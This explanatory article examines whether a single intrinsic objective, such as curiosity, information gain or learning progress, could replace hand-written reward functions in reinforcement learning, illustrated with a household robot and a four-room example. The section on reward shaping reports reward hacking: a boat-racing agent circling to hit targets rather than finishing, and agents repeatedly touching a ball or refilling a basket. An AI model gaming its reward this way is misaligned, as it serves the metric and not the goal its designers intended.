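# Can a single intrinsic objective replace hand-engineered reward functions for general AI agents?

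## What does it mean to replace a reward function with an intrinsic objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and in most applications people write the rule that produces it, such as a point for winning a game or a penalty for dropping a plate. Good rules are difficult to write, and each new task needs a new one. Some researchers therefore propose replacing these rules with a single objective, which the program would compute from its own experience using the same formula in every environment.

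### Agents, rewards and returns

Suppose somebody asks a household robot to tidy a room. The agent is the part of the system that makes the decisions. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the room, the socks on the floor and even the robot's own arm. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including motors and sensors. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and learning means improving the policy.

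"Improving" means raising the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the last object is in its place. If the robot finishes at step 100, that reward is worth 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, at the outset. If it finishes at step 200, the reward is worth about 0.14. A policy that tidies faster therefore earns a higher return, even without an explicit rule about speed.

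Sutton and Barto base their textbook on the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, also defines the agent's goal by its reward signal. On this view, removing the reward function removes the goal too, so anyone who does this has to explain where a new goal will come from.

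The tidy-room reward is simple to write but very hard to learn from because it is sparse, meaning it is zero for almost every state and action. If tidying the room took 30 correct choices in a row from 10 options each, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Until then, it would get no sign that one attempt was better than another. The usual methods for getting an agent to try new things are crude. In ε-greedy exploration, one of the simplest, the agent usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise takes a random one, which helps little when success requires a long sequence of correct actions. By contrast, a dense reward gives feedback at most steps, such as a little for each sock that gets nearer to the laundry basket.

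### Reward shaping, and rewards that miss the point

Adding such intermediate rewards to the original one is called reward shaping, and careless shaping can backfire. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for every sock it drops into the basket, the best policy may be to keep emptying and refilling the basket. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly, at the expense of the match.

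Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the trap. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that scores how promising each state is. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is the number of socks in the basket, γ is 0.9, and the basket starts with three socks. A robot that drops in a fourth earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6. Taking it out again earns 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3, which is discounted to −1.17, for a total of −0.57. A robot that stands still for those two steps earns −0.3 and then a discounted −0.27, which also totals −0.57, so adding and removing the sock has no advantage over standing still.

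For any potential Φ and any path, when the extra rewards are discounted and summed, every intermediate Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the first state and s_T is the state after T steps. The first state does not depend on the policy, and in a task without end the γᵀΦ(s_T) term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. All policies therefore gain or lose the same constant, so whichever was best before is still best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the theorem covers only the discounted total, and single steps around a loop can still carry positive shaping rewards. The converse also holds, with qualifications. Among extra rewards assigned to moves between states, only those derived from a potential leave the best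 policy unchanged in every environment.

So a designer can safely give an agent hints about *how* to reach a goal. Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward unchanged and supply the hint as a starting guess at each state's value. Murphy cites a proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to this for problems small enough to list every state in a table.

None of this helps if the original reward was wrong, since the theorem then preserves the best policy for the wrong reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the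 wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the course. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the optimal policy. OpenAI describes the score as a bad proxy for winning. On both accounts, the learning algorithm worked and the reward was at fault.

Designing a reward is even harder in a household, which has no official score. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dish-washing robot. Its engineer first rewards clean dishes per minute, then has to subtract for breakages, increase the reward for delicate glasses and heavy pots, and add terms for energy and noise. Every term needs a weight, and the choice of weights is arbitrary. When the robot's owner moves it to a student canteen with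 no delicate glassware, the weights no longer fit. According to Sutton and Barto, designers often adjust the reward by informal trial and error until the behaviour looks acceptable.

### Bonus, pretraining or sole objective

An intrinsic objective is a score that an agent computes only from its own observations, actions and internal model, and that is defined the same way in every environment. Belikov (2026) uses "intrinsic" in nearly this sense in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, where the reward may depend on what the agent observes during its lifetime but not on hidden properties of the environment. Moreno-Bote and colleagues instead call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own policy, for example if an action is rewarded more the less likely the agent was to take it. A fixed reward for bright images is therefore intrinsic under Belikov's definition but not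 under theirs.

A reward computed inside the agent can still be a task reward. For example, a tidiness detector running on a robot's own chip supplies a task reward, because people chose what it detects in order to get a room tidied. People still have to design an intrinsic objective, but they hope to write its formula once rather than writing a new reward function for each task.

Researchers make three quite different claims for such signals, and success with one often passes for support of another.

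In the most modest use, the intrinsic reward is a bonus. The agent maximises the task reward plus β times the intrinsic reward, where β is a weight that the designer sets. *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* (2021) notes that in practice the task reward is often sparse and the intrinsic reward dense, so the bonus keeps the agent exploring until it finds the task reward. A simple version gives an intrinsic reward of 1/√N on the agent's Nth visit to a state, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. The tidying robot would be drawn to corners it had not yet looked into, and the bonus for each corner would shrink with repeated visits. The task reward would still define a tidy room.

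Pretraining uses the intrinsic signal before any task is given. The robot might spend a week opening drawers and pushing objects around to learn a world model, which predicts what it will observe after each action. Only afterward is it asked to tidy. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic objectives for this kind of pretraining. On simulated bodies with joint sensors, many of them led to control as good as that of an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agent sees as images, the best objective reached 51 percent of the task-trained agent's performance. These are strong results for exploration without a task, but the experiment still used task rewards to train the component that carried out each task. The researchers kept that component from influencing the exploration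 or the world model.

The strongest claim is that the intrinsic signal should be the agent's only objective, permanently. Moreno-Bote and colleagues defend this as a theory of animal behaviour. In their theory, an animal has one unchanging objective, such as achieving the widest variety of future actions and states, and food and water are means to it. Thirst is a temporary drive that serves this objective, since a dehydrated animal soon has no variety left, and walking to a particular well is a goal that serves the thirst. In their simulation, a four-legged "ant" rewarded for rightward speed only ran to the right, while one given the variety objective walked, turned, rotated and jumped.

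The demonstration supports the claim that such an objective produces rich behaviour. It isn't evidence that the behaviour would be useful to anyone, because the ant had no assigned task. The same objective would give a robot a reason to recharge its battery, since a flat battery ends all variety in its behaviour, but no comparable reason to do a chore such as picking up socks.

An intrinsic objective replaces a reward function only if it is the agent's sole objective. Most successes so far have used intrinsic objectives as bonuses or for pretraining, where a task reward still defines good performance.

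### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Many proposed objectives are built from three quantities of information theory. These quantities are attractive because an agent can calculate them from probabilities alone. An agent with a world model has probabilities in any environment, and it can use them without task-specific concepts such as "sock".

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p, in bits, and entropy is the average surprise:

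H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Either face of a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, so the coin's entropy is 1 bit. Now take a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Heads carries only 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, but tails is rare, and the weighted average comes to about 0.47 bits. A coin that always lands heads has zero entropy. Ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

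The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

KL divergence is the average extra surprise from expecting Q when the truth is P. Suppose a drawer opens half the time, but a robot's model gives it a 90 percent chance of opening. The robot's average surprise is 1.74 bits, against 1 bit for a robot with a correct model, so the divergence is 0.74 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping them can change its value. If the drawer opens 90 percent of the time and the model gives it a 50 percent chance, the divergence is 0.53 bits. An objective built on a KL divergence therefore has to specify which distribution comes first.

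Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

where H(Y|Z) is the entropy that remains in Y once Z is known. Let the robot set a lamp's switch to "on" or "off" with equal probability. If the lamp always obeys, its state has 1 bit of entropy beforehand and none after one learns the robot's choice, so the mutual information between action and lamp is 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information falls to 0.53. If the lamp flickers at random and ignores the switch, it still has 1 bit of entropy, but the mutual information is zero. An objective that rewards entropy would value the flickering lamp as highly as the obedient one, and an objective that rewards influence would not. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, Belikov notes: it is the divergence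 of the two variables' actual joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent.

### The three jobs of a universal objective

An objective that did without task rewards altogether would have to do the work of several separate parts of a conventional agent.

One job of the objective is learning. It has to favour a model that predicts the room better, so that the robot finds out which drawers stick and which objects break. Another is exploration, which means choosing actions for what they will reveal, such as opening a cupboard for the first time. Conventional agents typically explore using a random-action rule or a bonus. The last job is goal pursuit, which means bringing about a particular state and maintaining it, even when doing so has become routine.

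Learning and exploration fit together fairly easily in one objective, since both concern what the robot does not yet know. Goal pursuit is harder to include. Once the robot can predict everything in the room, it learns nothing from tidying it again, so an objective based only on learning would give it no reason to tidy. The objective must also include a preference for a tidy floor over an untidy one. If an engineer specifies that preference by hand for each room and task, the objective still contains a hand-engineered reward function.

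## Why would anyone want one objective for every environment?

Danijar Hafner, who builds agents that learn inside their own world models, argued for a universal objective in two interviews on the podcast TalkRL, in 2023 and November 2025. He wants agents to learn most of what they know from objectives that don't depend on a task, with people's task preferences added on top.

### The work hidden in a reward

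Hafner starts from the premise that agents rarely learn a hard task from a sparse reward. The designer therefore adds detailed shaping rewards, which requires already knowing roughly how to solve the task. A tidying robot that earns points for opening the drawer, then for gripping the sock, then for lifting it, is following steps its designer chose. On this view, the designer still specifies the strategy, but through the reward, and reinforcement learning only works out the remaining details.

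AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, is the best counterexample. Its reward was 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that it still discovered new opening sequences in Go and learned to balance influence against territory, which earlier researchers had not managed to formalise. But Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, which household tasks lack.

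Hafner's own agents provide evidence on both sides. Dreamer 3 learned to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft, which takes about 30,000 steps, from rewards he describes as sparse. He had expected this to require human examples or a strong exploration objective. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of human play. Its designers split the route to the diamond into about 20 tasks, such as chopping trees and crafting a pickaxe, and in the final test they gave the agent a list of which tasks to do, in what order, and how many times. That list is an outline of the solution, which fits Hafner's argument. Writing 20 milestones is easy for one well-understood game, but doing the same for every chore in every home would take an enormous amount of work.

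He also objects that a task reward is tied to its domain, so one can always find an environment where it rewards the opposite of what people want. A reward for an empty floor works in a bedroom, but in a nursery it would lead the robot to dismantle a toy railway that children are still building. An information-based objective, by contrast, is defined in any environment.

However, an objective that can be defined in every environment may still be unwanted in some of them. A robot that seeks information might pull up the same track to see what happens, so the argument counts against any fixed objective, including an intrinsic one. A task reward also doesn't have to be a fixed formula. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot whose cleanliness score comes from occasional human inspection. An inspector in the nursery could withhold the reward, but inspections take people's time and give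 the robot little feedback between visits.

### The precedent from vision and language

In computer vision, engineers once wrote by hand the features that a program should look for in an image. Later programs learned features from pictures that people had labelled, and later still from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in hidden patches. This last approach is called self-supervised learning, because the training signal comes from the data itself. A program trained this way needs only a few labelled examples to learn a new classification. Language research followed a similar course. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a single objective, predicting text, has brought progress on grammar, summarisation and dialogue, which researchers had often studied as separate problems.

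In the 2025 interview on TalkRL, Hafner predicted the same progression for agents. First, people train models on existing data and act on the predictions themselves, as they do with a chatbot's answers. Training on narrow rewards comes next and has already begun. He expects that agents will eventually explore and learn to change their surroundings without a task, though he thinks it is too early for some of this in frontier models. Designers would then fine-tune the agents with a specific reward.

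Dreamer 4 offers some support for the first part of this forecast. Its world model first learned to predict video. Hafner reports that after learning to imitate human players, the agent beat an earlier OpenAI agent trained on about a hundred times as much data. His explanation is that a video frame contains far more information than the accompanying keypress, so predicting frames teaches a model more than predicting actions. The designers then added task rewards, which improved the agent further, especially on the harder tasks.

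Even Hafner's last stage ends with a task reward, so the precedent supports reward-free pretraining but not an intrinsic signal as the sole objective. The analogy to vision also has a gap, because an agent has to act to get its data, while a vision program is given its pictures. Silver and colleagues argue that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions, and so cannot produce goal-directed intelligence by itself.

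Hafner's reply depends on a distinction between static and adaptive objectives. A static objective is a preference tied to a particular domain, such as a reward for socks in the basket. He also counts a designer's built-in assumptions as static, such as a neural network's architecture or a penalty that keeps its internal representations in a certain shape. He sees nothing mathematically deep in these choices, which depend on the environment and on what somebody happens to want.

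Adaptive objectives increase information, using either past or future observations. An agent can fit its world model to past observations, which increases the information the model holds about them. It can also seek the future observations that its model would learn most from, or choose actions that have predictable effects on what it later observes. These last two objectives select actions, which answers the objection that prediction alone does not. A robot could use them to learn how every drawer in the house opens before anyone asks it to fetch socks.

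Adaptive objectives don't determine which drawer the socks belong in. Silver and colleagues make this objection to proposals to minimise surprise, which they say cannot be directed towards a wide range of goals, such as checkmating an opponent. Hafner doesn't really dispute it, since he classes such goals as static. In 2023 he listed task preferences, perhaps from human feedback or demonstrations, among the things an agent needs besides its adaptive objectives.

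Hafner made a related concession in 2025, when the interviewer asked about a video game in which a deadly bullet occupies one pixel. A model trained to reconstruct whole images might ignore the bullet, because one pixel barely affects its error. Hafner answered that no objective could "know a priori what you will care about", and that for a practical problem he would pay people to label the important signal. He was talking about what a model should represent, but goals are at least as difficult, because general-purpose training that can miss the bullet is unlikely to reveal whether the player wants to dodge it.

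### Could an ordinary reward be enough?

Silver and colleagues also want one principle behind all intelligent behaviour, and they think reward maximisation already provides it. They hypothesise that abilities such as perception, memory, language and social skill arise because they help an agent collect reward in a complex world. Almost any reward might be enough to produce these abilities. An agent given a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects would have to recognise pebbles and learn how tides move them, and might end up persuading people to help or founding a pebble-collecting company.

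If they are right, producing intelligence doesn't require a universal objective, because a universal *learning method* could work with whatever reward it received. The choice of reward would still matter as much as ever, since the company in the pebble example would be very capable but would collect far more pebbles than anyone wants. The hypothesis has little support. A critical TechTalks article, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls it so vague as to be almost meaningless and says the paper repeats its thesis without offering specific evidence. AlphaZero is specific evidence, though from a world much simpler than a kitchen. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and this practical difficulty drives people to intrinsic signals.

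The older reward hypothesis holds that a reward can express any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the ranking if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms.

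Four of these come from the economists' standard theory of rational choice:

- **Completeness:** the ranking covers every pair of options, if only to call them equal.
- **Transitivity:** it contains no cycles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged.
- **Continuity:** for any middling outcome, some gamble between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.

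The fifth axiom concerns time. Putting the same first step t in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), but may not alter it in any other way. The value u of a history then obeys

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is the rest of the history and r(t) is the reward for the first step. This is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

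Reasonable goals can violate these axioms. Suppose a robot should tidy as much as possible while breaking at most one plate every two days on average. A careful routine puts away one object a day and breaks nothing. A reckless one puts away ten but breaks a plate every day, which exceeds the limit, so the careful routine is better. If the robot does nothing every other day, the reckless routine averages five objects a day and stays within the limit, so it beats the careful one, which averages half an object. Adding the same idle days to both routines reverses their ranking, which the independence axiom forbids. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same kind.

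Other goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose the scissors and the glue should go in different drawers, but it doesn't matter which goes in which. No reward based only on the latest step can express this goal, because the right place for the glue depends on where the scissors went. Letting the reward also depend on the scissors' location solves the problem. Abel and colleagues had already proved, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), that rewards of this kind cannot express some tasks. They also found efficient algorithms that decide whether a task is expressible and construct a reward if it is.

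Values such as justice and mercy are a harder case, because some philosophers think they cannot be ranked against each other. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that exclude both incomparable values and values with no common measure. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) also argue in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that a single number is not sufficient. An intrinsic objective is usually a single number too, so it has much of the same problem.

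Some intrinsic objectives fall outside the reward hypothesis for another reason. An agent that values variety may prefer an even mixture of turning left and turning right to always turning the same way. Under the axioms, a mixture is worth the average of its parts, so it can never beat them both. A fixed reward on histories therefore cannot express a preference for variety itself, and the score must also depend on the agent's policy.

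The theorem also has a version in which the goal belongs to a designer, who may observe things the agent does not. An objective that the agent computes only from its own experience may therefore miss what the designer cares about. For example, if the robot's owner cares whether she can find her keys in the morning, but the robot never sees her look for them, its observations may not show whether she can.

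### Where animals' drives come from

Animals seem to manage without anyone writing them a reward function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount the classic evidence in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow argued that rhesus monkeys must have a drive to manipulate objects, because they would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without external reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Belikov notes that bumblebees roll small balls without any reward.

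The evidence suggests that such behaviour is not a by-product of hunger and similar needs. Psychologists once hoped to explain it that way, since an animal might explore because exploring had led to food before. But children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned much of a connection with food. A learned reward also loses its power unless the animal keeps encountering the food associated with it, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without such reminders.

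These drives probably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce. Belikov accepts this too, although he stresses that nature does not define a reward function. Selection would then have produced an animal's curiosity, much as engineers design a robot's reward.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. They take a learning agent, a range of environments it might be born into and a fitness function F, which scores a whole lifetime h. Each reward function r leads the agent to learn different behaviour and so to live a different life. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness:

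r* = argmax E[F(h)],

with the maximum taken over the available reward functions and the average over environments and chance events. The agent learns from r alone, and F matters only for choosing r.

In one experiment, the agents lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. After opening a box, an agent had one time step to eat the food before it escaped, and fitness was the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of an agent's 20,000 steps, so it could not raise its fitness in that time. The best reward function nonetheless gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. That difference was enough to keep agents opening boxes before there was any food, so they could eat well as soon as it appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on eating had to start learning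 at that point.

In another experiment, only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best of 3,240 reward functions penalised thirst, although drinking did not directly increase fitness. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and some agents with a strong incentive to avoid thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

So an intrinsic signal can be useful and still be engineered, by evolution or by a search program. This weakens the argument from animals but doesn't defeat the proposal, because its supporters want to design one formula once and have never claimed that it needs no design. A signal selected over a wide enough range of environments might be what they want. But selecting it would require a fitness function, and people would have to specify what they want there too. The best signal also depended on the environments and the learner, which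 gives little reason to expect the same one to be best everywhere.

### Learning the intrinsic reward

Trying every candidate works only for very simple reward functions. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a neural network that computes the reward. Each agent started with a random policy and learned only from the network's output. The researchers adjusted the network by gradient ascent so that agents trained on it would collect more task reward over their whole lifetimes.

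The trained network learned to encourage exploration when it was useful. In a set of rooms with an invisible goal, it rewarded agents for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for going straight back to it. Two standard curiosity bonuses kept drawing agents away to explore after they had found the goal. In another environment, the reward for collecting object A was between −1 and 1, the reward for C was between 0 and 0.5, and the reward for B was never above 0. The network led agents to avoid B from the start, try A and C, and settle on the better one. When the rewards for A and C swapped every 250 episodes, the network began penalising the object that was currently better shortly before each swap, which made agents switch faster.

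These results support the optimal reward argument, since curiosity fitted to a particular kind of world beat general-purpose curiosity. They are weaker evidence for a universal objective, because the researchers trained a separate network for each kind of world, and all the worlds were small grids. Each network also received the agent's past task rewards as input, so its output was not strictly intrinsic.

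The learned rewards carried over to new kinds of agent. Zheng and colleagues reversed the controls, so that "left" moved an agent right, and in another test added diagonal moves. The same reward network still trained new agents successfully, and it also worked with a different learning algorithm. RL², which transfers a learned policy instead of a reward, did better than the reward network when the controls stayed the same but poorly when they were reversed. The reward network scored changes in the agent's situation, not the actions that caused them, so reaching the right object earned the same reward whichever button took the agent there.

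## What do the main intrinsic signals reward, and where does each go wrong?

The main intrinsic signals reward different things, and a robot in a building with four rooms can illustrate the differences. The first room is empty. The second has a screen of 200 pixels, each of which turns black or white at random at every step. The third holds a puzzle box that the robot has never seen, with levers that open it according to a fixed rule. The fourth has 100 switches, each with its own lamp, and the robot already knows which switch works which lamp. In every room the robot can stand still or move in four directions, and nobody has given it a task. Anyone who wants a useful robot would probably want it to start with the puzzle.

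### Prediction error

The simplest form of artificial curiosity rewards the robot for surprises. The reward is the squared distance between what its world model f predicts and what the robot then sees:

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖².

The signal, the model's prediction error, takes little extra computation because the model already needs it for training. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on this signal alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a long rally leaves a complicated, hard-to-predict pattern of bricks, so the curious agent learned to keep the ball in play. It also avoided running out of lives, because that restarted the game with the full wall, which it had already seen many times.

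The agents did badly when the model had to predict raw pixels, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. They did better when a neural network first reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the model predicted those. Even a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well.

In the building, the puzzle and the screen both produce large prediction errors at first, while the empty room and the switches produce almost none. The puzzle's reward shrinks as the model learns how the levers work, but the screen's stays high, so the robot ends up watching it indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

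### Why the screen never becomes boring

If a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, and a model with enough data will settle there. It will still be off by 0.5 on every frame, a squared error of 0.25. Over 200 such pixels, the total stays at 50 however long the robot watches. A lever has a definite effect, so the error in predicting it can fall to zero. A reward based on prediction error doesn't distinguish error the robot can eliminate by learning from error it can't.

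One remedy is to predict only what the robot can influence. A network learns to predict the robot's action from the observations before and after it, and the features it develops replace the raw image. Random pixels don't help predict whether the robot moved left, so training doesn't push the network to keep them. Belikov calls this an easy workaround, but it fails if the robot holds the screen's remote control. When the picture changes only at the press of a button, a new picture reveals the press, so the features include the noise again. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how researchers exposed this weakness by giving an agent a remote control.

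In a 2020 interview on TalkRL, Hafner argued that whether the agent's model can learn the environment matters more than whether the environment is random. A screen showing the output of a fixed but complicated formula is predictable in principle, but a model too small to represent the formula can't predict it any better than noise. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm holding a bunch of keys. The way each key swings isn't inherently random, but it is so hard to predict that a curious robot could keep playing with the keys and ignore everything else.

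In practice, an agent has to decide when to give up on something, and Hafner thinks it can never really know. He advises learning the easiest things first. An agent that does so will eventually learn everything it can, then get stuck on the next hardest thing.

### Information gain and disagreement

Information gain pays only for uncertainty that the robot can reduce. Let w stand for the unknown rules of the building. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, define the expected gain from an action as the mutual information between those rules and the next observation:

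I(s′; w | s, a) = H(s′ | s, a) − H(s′ | w, s, a).

The first term is the robot's total uncertainty about what it will see. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the rules. For a pixel the robot knows to be random, the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Suppose the robot has narrowed the puzzle to two equally likely rules, and the left lever opens the box under only one of them. The result of pulling the lever has 1 bit of total uncertainty and would have none if the robot knew the rule, so the expected gain is 1 bit. A second pull gains nothing because the robot already knows the rule.

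An exact calculation would need a probability for every possible model of the world. Researchers usually train a few models instead, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ. With K models predicting μ₁ to μ_K, and μ̄ as their average, the reward is the variance

D(s, a) = Σ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1).

Pathak and colleagues used five models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the data. If the models initially predict 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 for a pixel that is randomly 0 or 1, their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 0.085. After thousands of frames, all five predict about 0.5. Each is still wrong by about 0.5 on every frame, but the variance, which is the reward, is close to zero, so the robot gains almost nothing by watching the screen.

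Hafner explained the difference on TalkRL with two displays of a board game, one showing random moves and the other expert moves. For the random board, the models' predictions soon converge on the next stone landing on any empty point. For the expert board, they converge much later, only after the models have learned as much of the experts' play as they can represent. The agent therefore spends more time on the expert board, where there is more to learn.

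Disagreement can still mislead the robot. At the start, its models disagree about the screen as much as about the puzzle, so it has to watch some noise before it can ignore the screen. Pathak and colleagues expect models to converge on an average for things too hard to learn, just as they do for noise. But models too weak to learn a pattern could instead settle on different bad approximations, and their disagreement would keep the robot there. Because Sekar and colleagues assume a fixed amount of noise in every prediction, their robot also earns nothing for learning that one lever is less reliable than another if both have the same average effect.

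What the information is about also matters. Belikov considers rewarding an agent for learning the current state of the world instead of its rules. Every throw of a fair die then yields ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, and the agent can keep throwing it forever. By the same reasoning, each new frame on the screen would yield 200 bits.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues list the noisy TV as the characteristic paradox of information gain, because an agent that doesn't know the picture is random may keep looking for hidden messages. That seems too pessimistic for an ensemble, which stops looking once its members agree, but the worry is fair for an agent whose beliefs always allow for another undiscovered pattern.

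Once the robot has solved the puzzle, information gain about the rules is zero in all four rooms, and it has no preference left.

### Rewarding past novelty, or planning for it

Signals based on novelty change as the robot learns, which makes them awkward to maximise. Most agents calculate the novelty of a place only after getting there. Suppose the robot finds a hidden drawer in the puzzle box. It receives a large reward, and its learning algorithm makes the same actions more likely, but by then the drawer is no longer new. The next visit earns little, the algorithm makes those actions less likely, and the robot goes back to trying things at random. On TalkRL, Hafner called this retrospective exploration. He conceded that real networks generalise between similar situations and so do better, but he considers the lag an important reason many curious agents need billions of steps.

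Sekar and colleagues built Plan2Explore, an agent that plans ahead to find novelty. It trains a world model and an ensemble on everything it has seen. It then imagines many action sequences in the world model and trains a policy to reach the situations where the ensemble disagrees most. Imagined experience contains no new facts about the building, so the reward stays fixed while the policy improves. The robot then acts, adds what it sees to its data and repeats the process.

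Disagreement among the robot's models suits planning because the robot can calculate it from predictions alone, before it moves, whereas basic prediction error also requires the real next observation. Still, the robot cannot plan to open a hidden drawer that is missing from its models. It can only plan to handle the parts of the box about which its models disagree.

### Learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, and later Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed rewarding the *fall* in prediction error:

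r = ‖f_old(s, a) − s′‖ − ‖f_new(s, a) − s′‖,

where f_old and f_new are the world model before and after a round of training. If the error on the puzzle drops from 5 to 4, the robot earns 1. The error on the screen stays at about 7 (the square root of 50), so watching it earns nothing on average. Belikov presents the formula as an approximation to the KL divergence between the robot's beliefs about its model after an observation and before it. Learning progress is in effect information gain, measured after the event.

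Schmidhuber also described the idea in terms of compression. If a record of lever pulls takes 1,000 bits to store, but only 200 once the robot has found the rule behind them, the robot's reward is the 800 bits saved. The robot can never shorten a recording of the random screen, so it gets no reward for watching it.

The robot therefore goes to the puzzle first, as most people would want, and leaves once it has solved it. But progress is hard to measure. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, the pixel turns out to be 1, and training moves the prediction to 0.51. The error on that frame has fallen by 0.01, although the robot has learned nothing useful. A designer can avoid this by measuring improvement on other observations, but that takes more data. The robot may also leave a puzzle too early if its predictions don't improve until a late breakthrough.

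*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested two signals that Schmidhuber published in 1991, using a 30-by-30 grid where each cell displayed 200 black or white pixels. The pattern was fixed in half the cells and random on every visit in the other half. With one signal, the model's average error on the fixed patterns was still 7.11 after 35,000 steps, about the same as guessing 0.5 for every pixel, so the agent had learned almost nothing about them. With the other signal, the error fell to 2.94.

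A 900-cell grid is much simpler than a camera image, however. In 2019 Pathak and colleagues noted that researchers had demonstrated learning-progress methods only on low-dimensional inputs and that these methods were difficult to scale to images. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new learning-progress method, inspired by evidence that people monitor their own learning progress, but still describes robust exploration around noisy screens as an open problem.

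### Counts and state entropy

The 1/√N bonus for seldom-visited states rewards exploration without measuring predictability. Over a long period, it encourages a high entropy of visited states, H(S). If the state is only which room the robot is in, H(S) reaches its maximum of 2 bits when the robot divides its time equally among the four rooms. Of the signals so far, only this one encourages the robot to spend as much time in the empty room as in each of the others.

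With camera images, hardly any state occurs twice, so exact counts are useless. Some methods train a model to estimate how common an image is. Others measure the distance from the current observation to its nearest neighbours in memory. Keller and colleagues explain that a large distance suggests the robot has seen little like it. A popular alternative, random network distillation (RND), passes each observation through a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to reproduce the output. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar observations.

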